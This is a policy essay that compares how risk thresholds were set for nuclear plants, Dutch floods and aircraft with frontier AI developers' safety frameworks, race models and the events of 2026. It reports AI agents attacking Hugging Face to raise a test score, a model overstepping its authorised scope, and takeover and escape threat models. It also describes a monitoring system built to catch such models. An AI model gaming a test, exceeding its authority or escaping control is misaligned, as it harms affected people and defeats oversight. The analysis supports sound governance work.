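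The Dutch therefore kept the limit on individual risk, which is easy to apply because a planner can draw a line around a plant and forbid houses inside it. The limit on group risk, which dealt directly with mass deaths, became negotiable. A strict group limit creates more opponents because it can stop a town from building homes or offices even where each resident's own risk is very low.

Ben Ale, a Dutch risk analyst, found in *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005) that British and Dutch risk limits were similar but worked differently in law. A British operator that meets the upper limit must still look for reasonable improvements, whereas a Dutch operator that meets the legal limit has little reason to do more. Binding limits are easier to enforce, but operators may aim only to meet them.

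Dutch flood standards started with experts and reached the statute book much later. In February 1953 a North Sea storm broke through the dikes and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The government appointed the Delta Committee, made up mostly of engineers, and the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out for it how high the dikes should be. In a simplified version of his model, every extra metre of height *h* costs *k*, a flood causes damage *V*, the yearly chance of a flood falls from *P*₀ by a factor of e^(−*αh*), and *δ* is the discount rate. Then:

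total cost = *kh* + *P*₀e^(−*αh*)*V* / *δ*

The cost is lowest when the last guilder spent on the dike saves one guilder of expected damage. At that point:

yearly chance of a flood = *kδ* / (*αV*)

If the land behind a dike becomes twice as valuable, the acceptable chance of a flood halves. For the densely populated centre of Holland, the optimal chance came to about 1 in 125,000 a year. In 1960 the committee recommended dikes that could withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. This figure looks looser, but it describes how often the water reaches that level, and a sound dike doesn't necessarily fail as soon as the water goes higher. The formula also leaves the hardest judgement to whoever chooses *V*, which has to include some value for the lives lost.

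The Dutch parliament passed a law for the coastal works in 1958, but safety standards only became part of statute with the Flood Defences Act, which took effect in 1996. In 2017, after years of preparation with provinces and regional water authorities, parliament replaced them with standards for individual stretches of dike. The new standards aim to limit the yearly risk of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind a dike by 2050, with stricter protection where a flood would do more damage. A purely economic calculation would have protected thinly populated areas less. Since 2024 the figures have been in a government decree instead of the statute, which makes them easier to revise.

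### The one-in-a-billion aircraft failure

The limit for aircraft came from engineering practice. In the 1960s, British engineers used numerical targets for automatic landing systems because a fault near the ground could kill everyone on board. British and French authorities applied similar methods to Concorde. E. Lloyd and W. Tye explained the reasoning in *Systematic Safety*, which the British Civil Aviation Authority published in 1982. European guidance for large aircraft still gives the same derivation.

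Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe causes. About a tenth of these accidents resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems, such as its hydraulics or flight controls. The engineers decided that a new design should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. To divide this among the systems, they assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failure conditions that would be catastrophic:

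1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

Only the first two numbers come from accident data. The European guidance says that the engineers chose the figure of 100 failure conditions "arbitrarily". Without it, nobody could judge whether one system was safe enough until they had analysed every system on the aircraft. But if an aircraft had 1,000 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, they would together cause one accident per million hours, which is the whole accident rate with which the calculation began.

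Using the past accident rate as the starting point was also a choice. Past danger doesn't show that passengers should accept the same danger in future, though "no worse than today" is an easy standard for engineers and regulators to agree on. The standard also limits accidents per flight hour, not the total number. At the permitted rate, system failures would cause about one serious accident a year if the world's airliners flew 10 million hours a year, and about eight if they flew 80 million.

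Since 1970, US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules have required catastrophic system failures to be "extremely improbable". In 1982 an FAA advisory circular interpreted this phrase using the one-in-a-billion figure, and European authorities used the same figure in guidance to their joint code. An advisory circular describes one way to comply with a rule and is not binding, but in practice manufacturers follow it because they cannot sell an airliner until the authority has certified the design. When the FAA rewrote the rule in 2024 to bring it closer to the European one, it again described the standard in words and left the figure in guidance.

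Manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions took part in the committees that worked on these rules, and anyone could comment on the American proposals. No legislature voted on the figure, and no inquiry asked passengers about it. Passengers have accepted it mainly by continuing to fly, but people under flight paths have not made that choice.

### Self-policing under a regulator

American nuclear operators also supervise one another. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and in December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn one another's results at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers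 them when setting premiums.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. This gave good operators a reason to put pressure on bad ones. Rees also found that INPO depended on the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to punish. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then told the company's board how badly management had failed, and the president soon resigned.

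INPO tries to push operators above the NRC's minimum, but it doesn't decide what risk of catastrophe the public should bear. Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer who wanted technologists to leave value judgements to society, argued in 1981 that owners might need more safety to protect their investment in a plant than the public would demand, according to the NRC history. He still wanted the NRC to set requirements for remote siting and containment, which protect people nearby but not the plant.

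His argument is much weaker for AI. A core melt destroys a very expensive reactor even if it harms nobody outside, as happened at Three Mile Island. If terrorists use an AI model to make a pathogen, the developer still has a working model. It could face lawsuits and public anger, but only if someone traces the attack to the model. The nuclear operators of 1979 were also mostly regional monopolies that lost little by sharing safety information, whereas frontier developers compete for the same customers. An AI version of INPO might still help spread good practice, but Peach Bottom suggests that it would need a regulator's backing.

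| Case | Who proposed the level | Who decided | Legal form | Who was consulted | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | Expert advisory committee; industry made rival proposals | NRC commissioners, 1986 | Policy statement, beside the statutory "adequate protection" | Workshops and public comment, then a two-year trial | Text unchanged; new rules in 2026 let applicants propose other measures |
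| British nuclear power | HSE, at Layfield's request | HSE, 1988 and 1992 | Guidance under a general statutory duty | Inquiry participants, then public comment | Extended to industrial risks generally in 2001 |
| Dutch hazardous plants | Environment ministry | Government, with parliament's scrutiny | Policy in 1989, partly binding decree in 2004 | Mainly parliament and affected authorities | Group limit became a guide value, then largely gave way to mapped zones |
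| Dutch floods | Delta Committee, 1960 | Parliament, from 1996 | Statute, then decree from 2024 | Experts at first, later regional authorities | Minimum protection for each person added in 2017 |
| Aircraft systems | Engineers in industry and government | Aviation authorities | Guidance on how to meet a binding rule | Industry committees and public comment | American rule moved closer to Europe's in 2024 |
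| INPO | Presidential commission urged self-policing | Nuclear operators, 1979 | Private standards for members | Nuclear operators | Works alongside the NRC and sets no public risk limit |

### How far the analogy with AI holds

Aviation had accident records before anyone set a safety target. Nuclear regulators had far fewer accidents to count, but they knew how often pumps and valves fail and could combine these rates into an estimate for a whole plant. Frontier AI has no record of catastrophes and no parts with known failure rates, so nuclear power is the closer precedent. To cope with weak evidence, the NRC limited both the chance of core damage and the chance that containment would then fail, so that public safety did not depend on a single estimate. An AI regulator could likewise set separate requirements for preventing attacks that use a model and for limiting the damage if prevention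 failed.

The precedents are least helpful for deliberate attacks. When the NRC issued its trial goals in 1983, it left out sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. The Dutch formula and the aviation target also concern accidents. None of these numbers was meant to cover a risk like that of a terrorist who gets help from a language model. For attacks, the NRC instead specifies a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to repel. An AI regulator could similarly specify the skill, time and money of the attackers that safeguards must defeat. It would still accept some risk from stronger attackers, but it wouldn't have to estimate how many there are.

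An aviation authority approves a particular design, and the manufacturer needs further approval to make a major change. Engineers can list the failures that would bring the aircraft down, although the often-cited figure of one hundred such failures was a guess. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI model, and a developer may replace the model within months. Nuclear regulators have had a milder form of this problem. A limit on core melts makes little sense for a reactor whose fuel is already molten, whereas a limit on deaths applies to any design. Similarly, an AI risk threshold stated in deaths could outlast several generations of models, while the tests and capability thresholds used to apply it would need frequent revision.

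A public authority could refuse permission in all of these cases except flood defence, where the government itself was responsible for the dikes. The NRC could withhold a licence, a Dutch town could refuse a building permit, and the FAA could decline to certify an aircraft. Even a risk figure in non-binding guidance matters when a company can't operate without approval. Frontier developers in the United States and the European Union need no comparable licence before they release a model. The NRC now lets reactor companies propose how to measure their own risk, much as AI companies do in their safety frameworks, but a reactor company can't start its plant until the NRC is satisfied.

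A legislature could introduce licensing for AI without first agreeing on a risk threshold. American regulators licensed reactors for decades under a standard of "adequate protection", and Britain approved Sizewell B before the HSE published its figures for tolerable risk. The drawback is that outsiders could not tell how much risk the regulators were accepting, and the regulators may not have known either.

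A nuclear plant or chemical works also has neighbours. The NRC assesses the risk of sudden death within 1 mile of a plant and of cancer death within 10 miles, Dutch planners mark their risk limits on a map, and Layfield could hear objections from people in Suffolk. Radiation can cross borders in a severe accident, but most of the people at risk usually live in the country that licenses the plant. An AI model's victims could be anywhere, so there is no local population to consult.

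Aircraft are a closer parallel to AI because they cross borders. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet an international minimum, and they can refuse aircraft that fall below it. Governments could agree on a similar minimum for AI models. But while a country can protect its people from an unsafe aircraft by turning it away, banning an unsafe model would still leave them exposed to a pathogen that someone makes with it abroad.

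## Developers setting their own thresholds

Some AI companies had begun to set their own risk thresholds before governments encouraged them to. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds. Governments there encouraged companies to do so and promised to work towards common thresholds for AI risk.

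### What companies and governments promised at Seoul

Besides setting out its thresholds for "intolerable" risk, each company promised not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The law firm Freshfields notes in its summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, that each company would judge for itself what was intolerable.

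The commitments asked companies to define their thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to explain how they had arrived at them. The commitments did not require a government's approval, and they gave no role to countries without a frontier developer.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. China did not sign, although the Chinese company Zhipu had joined the companies' promise.

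The companies had agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several did, and more companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). But governments included no shared thresholds in the final Paris statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Companies kept applying their own thresholds, with no international ones to compare them with.

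### What counts as too much

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers four kinds of dangerous ability or use. The first two are help with known chemical and biological weapons and help with new ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, for instance by corrupting the training of their successors. The fourth is the automation of research in fields such as weapons development and AI.

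Anthropic thinks a developer whose model reaches one of these levels should make a "strong argument" for its safety. For weapons, the developer should show that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. But Anthropic doesn't specify how large an increase is significant. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 a year doubles the risk but adds only 1 in 10,000, so people could emphasise whichever figure supported their view on releasing the model.

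The policy also requires Anthropic to weigh risks against benefits. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report in which it estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits to the world justify it. Anthropic can therefore accept a higher risk from a more useful model without amending its policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known weapon, while a Critical one could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, the framework also requires such safeguards during development.

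The critical website AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right, because a safeguard that stops 90 per cent of attackers lets through a hundred times as many as one that stops 99.9 per cent, and OpenAI could call either one sufficient.

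The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before a general release, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) began from outcomes instead. Meta would stop developing a model if the model would uniquely enable a listed catastrophic scenario and the company could not reduce the risk.

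xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to a number. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. This is a test score, not a probability of harm. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, somebody who asked 14 times would probably get an answer. The framework doesn't say how likely that answer would be to lead to an attack.

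### Who inside the company decides

None of these frameworks states what probability of catastrophe the company would accept, so the tolerance depends heavily on who interprets words such as "sufficiently" and "significantly".

| Company | Who accepts the risk | Who can overrule | Who amends the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, through its general authority over management | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
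| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | No outside body | Google |

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report. It then normally goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. The board and the trust have to give their own approval only when a comparison with the risks from other companies' models is a major part of the argument for going ahead.

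Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's consent to the choice of reviewer. Otherwise, outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report omits information a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers may publish their disagreement, but they can't stop a release.

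At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which assesses each model and recommends what to do. The group can't block a decision, and the leadership can decide without it. Amendments to the framework follow the same procedure, so whoever accepts a risk can also rewrite the rule for accepting it, unless the board intervenes. Anthropic separates these powers better because only its board can approve an amendment.

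### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI, took this to imply that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet that standard. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that description.

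Anthropic now promises some safeguards regardless of what other companies do, including its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It moved more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

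Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. A footnote already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent ones. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to "reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it couldn't introduce the required safeguards at once, but Anthropic would decide what was acceptable.

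Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite partly to how hard it is to know when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The company also blamed slow government action and the cost of the strongest safeguards. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

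Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. They first disliked the change, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the change was "massive" because the policy had clearly been presented as unconditional.

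Williams and Freund are probably right that Anthropic would have been unlikely to pause. If so, its actual tolerance may have changed little. Its stated tolerance did become looser, because Anthropic can now proceed with a risk it considers high if it publishes its reasons.

Version 3.0 also dropped a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy changes, admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, met only if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that the model was below the old threshold.

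In July Anthropic resolved another ambiguity in the higher threshold by choosing the less demanding interpretation. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools brought it back to normal. The tools have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold because overall progress has not sped up. It reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a fair argument, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to accept it.

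### Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It later announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

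None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy covered this danger. Version 3.0 had dropped the earlier policy's references to cyber operations without explanation. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its thresholds required, but outsiders could not have predicted its decision from them, and a bolder chief executive could have released the model to everyone without breaching them. Anthropic also chose who received protection first, although a hospital outside the programme might run the same flawed software as a bank inside it.

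OpenAI had a threshold for hacking, and a model called Astra reached it a few months later. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not set out that standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a temporary pause in some training, stricter isolation of the computers running Astra, and plans to revise the framework, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Two days later,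 it released GPT-6 Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful hacking.

The release came 27 days after OpenAI first concluded that the model might be Critical. The new safeguards may well have been adequate. But OpenAI had defined the level, chosen the safeguards and judged them sufficient, so outsiders had no earlier standard against which to check its judgement.

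OpenAI decided differently about the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The decision fits the Preparedness Framework, which lists following instructions and submitting to reliable oversight among the grounds for considering a powerful model safe.

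OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how often a model may overstep its authority before the company has to hold it back. A model that did so in 1 of every 10,000 tasks would overstep 100 times a day if it carried out a million tasks daily. Some of these incidents might be trivial, such as opening the wrong file, while others might resemble a real cyberattack. OpenAI's leaders had to decide how many of each kind were too many, and their answer could differ for the next model.

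### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The companies are to police themselves, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court.

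Some of the accord's measures already existed. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and about once a year Anthropic commissions a review of whether it has followed its main procedures. The accord could be an improvement for a company without such arrangements, because an auditor might discover, for example, that the company had skipped a test or misreported a result.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Anthropic's yearly review covers procedure but not the substance of the company's decisions. If auditors under the accord work the same way, they could confirm that a company had followed every step and still have no basis for saying that the risk was too high. The accord therefore strengthens the checking of companies' judgements, but companies still set their own tolerance.

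### The case for leaving the decision with developers

Companies can write rules at a level of detail that a legislature could hardly match. In August OpenAI described a system that inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious kind of alarm, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. An outside body would have struggled to design this system, and a statute that prescribed it might be obsolete within a year.

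Developers can also act before the law requires them to. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although no statute required it to, and OpenAI added monitoring requirements for Astra once it suspected the model was Critical. Anthropic says its own policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, which some competitors then imitated.

The argument that developers should set the tolerance because they know their models best is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had better access to its models than anyone else, and it still couldn't tell whether they had crossed its biological threshold. A regulator would have known even less, so this isn't a reason to exclude developers from the assessment. But the less conclusive the evidence is, the less a developer's expertise supports letting it choose the tolerance.

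### The case against

The companies have a very large financial interest in finding the risk acceptable. Anthropic has raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and has confidentially filed a draft registration for a stock market listing. Its trustees have no shares, which reduces this conflict of interest, but the chief executive makes the ordinary decisions.

Companies can also revise their thresholds whenever they become inconvenient. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many changes were sensible, and some added obligations. But in 2024 the company finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed testing. In May 2025, the same month it activated its next security standard, it excluded sophisticated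 insiders from the threats that standard had to stop. Anthropic argued that theft by a few employees would not greatly affect the risk. Each explanation is plausible, but a regulator who moved a deadline or narrowed a standard would usually have to justify the change to someone else first.

Independent comparisons suggest that the frameworks were weak even before these latest changes. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best provisions from all twelve would have reached only 52 per cent. The criteria reflect the researchers' own view of good risk management, so a company that rejects numerical tolerances loses points. But the top-scoring company could have risen from 35 to 52 per cent by adopting provisions that other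 companies already had.

Even with better frameworks, companies would still lack a mandate from the people exposed to the risk. Anthropic itself seems to favour outside control. Its current policy states that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. It suggests this could be done through national regulation, for example, with similar standards of evidence across countries, and proposes independent auditors as a shorter-term measure.

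## How the least cautious competitor sets the tolerance in practice

Each developer's safety framework covers only its own models, but the public bears the risk from every developer's models. The risks that developers separately accept therefore add up, and the least cautious developer can account for most of the total.

Suppose five developers run yearly risks of catastrophe of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 1.11 per cent, and the last developer contributes 90 per cent of it. If all five ran the middle developer's risk of 1 in 10,000, the total would be only 0.05 per cent. If the four more cautious developers eliminated their risks entirely, the total would fall only to 1 per cent, whereas if the least cautious developer halved its risk, the total would fall to 0.61 per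 cent.

This result depends on how much the developers' risks differ. If all five ran a risk of 1 in 1,000, each would contribute a fifth of the total. Adding the risks also assumes that they are separate, but a terrorist who can choose among equally capable models would probably pick the one with the weakest safeguards, which makes the least cautious developer matter even more.

### The unilateralist's curse

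Five equally careful developers can also expose the public to a large risk, because a dangerous release needs only one of them to make a mistake. Suppose each has built a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 0.1 chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Each company is right nine times out of ten, yet the chance of a dangerous release is 41 per cent.

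Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The most optimistic judge decides, even if the average judgement is accurate. They assume that everyone acts for the common good, so the curse doesn't depend on greed. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to misjudge the harm for the rabbits to be introduced.

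AI developers use similar tests and training methods, so their errors may well be correlated. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a dangerous release would be only 10 per cent. But shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Requiring at least three of the five to agree before a release would cut the chance of a dangerous one to under 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but would leave it at 10 per cent if their errors were fully shared.

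Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests. They can pool their evidence, or each can require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, both the true value of an action and the errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1. A lone decision-maker should then act on any estimate above zero, but each of four should wait for an estimate above 1. Commercial developers have a reason to do the opposite, since they can lose customers by waiting.

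An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. Someone who defies the majority is sometimes right, and a general rule would stop that person too. The objection is weaker for catastrophic risks, because a developer that waits too long can still release its model later, while nobody can undo a release that leads to a pandemic.

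### Race models

Competition can also change how careful each developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

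A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") measures how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). Therefore:

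probability of disaster = 1 − *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams take full precautions and the probability is zero. For *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners. Information about capability increases the danger in these examples because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

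When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', all teams choose the same safety level. A race can therefore lower everyone's standards even if no team is reckless, as long as each expects the others to compromise on safety.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies the result on information. Rivals who learn about one another's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners to win if they find they are close. Publishing test results could therefore ease competition in one race and intensify it in another.

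In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing against an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game can't reproduce the pressures on a company's board, but the finding suggests that the least cautious competitor may often be the one that is behind.

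In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that racing companies take 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. Because the racing figures are assumptions, the comparison illustrates how racing can raise the risk and isn't a forecast.

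In Gan's model, each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only part of the danger its speed adds. When one company slows alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. Gan argues that the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because audits don't change what a company gains from speed. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 per cent.

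Gan also finds that the race would end if every company published its technical results immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. But in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the results too.

### Clauses that measure risk against rivals

Some safety frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when assessing risk. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce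 the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's old policy had a similar clause, and its current one still lets the company cite rivals' risks when it justifies going ahead.

The reasoning behind such clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use another company's model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards fail against 1 attacker in 100, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards fail against 20 in 100. OpenAI could relax its safeguards until they fail against 19 in 100 and still be stricter than the rival. If every attacker already knew about the rival's model and could easily switch to it, the total risk might hardly change.

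Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. Some attackers will know only the more famous model, and for them the chance of success in this example has risen nineteenfold. Others may combine two models with different strengths. The argument is even weaker for loss of control, because each additional unsafe system can escape by itself. A developer may also misjudge its rival's safeguards, since companies keep some of them secret and struggle to measure even their own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company weaken its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

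Standards can also slip gradually. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10 per cent more risk than the other did in its latest release. Neither has OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than its rival. Nobody may object to any single increase, but after 24 releases the risk is about ten times what it was. OpenAI's requirement would prevent it from taking part in this escalation, but would still let it raise its own risk to just below that of a less cautious rival.

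### The pauses and appeals of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

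On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People this senior could have argued for a slowdown inside their own companies. They probably turned to the government because no company can slow down its rivals.

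In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an immediate slowdown in AI progress. Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its own successors. He also feared that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

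Amodei committed Anthropic to only one of his three steps without waiting for others. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's to check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Limiting the pace of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of it with government support, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

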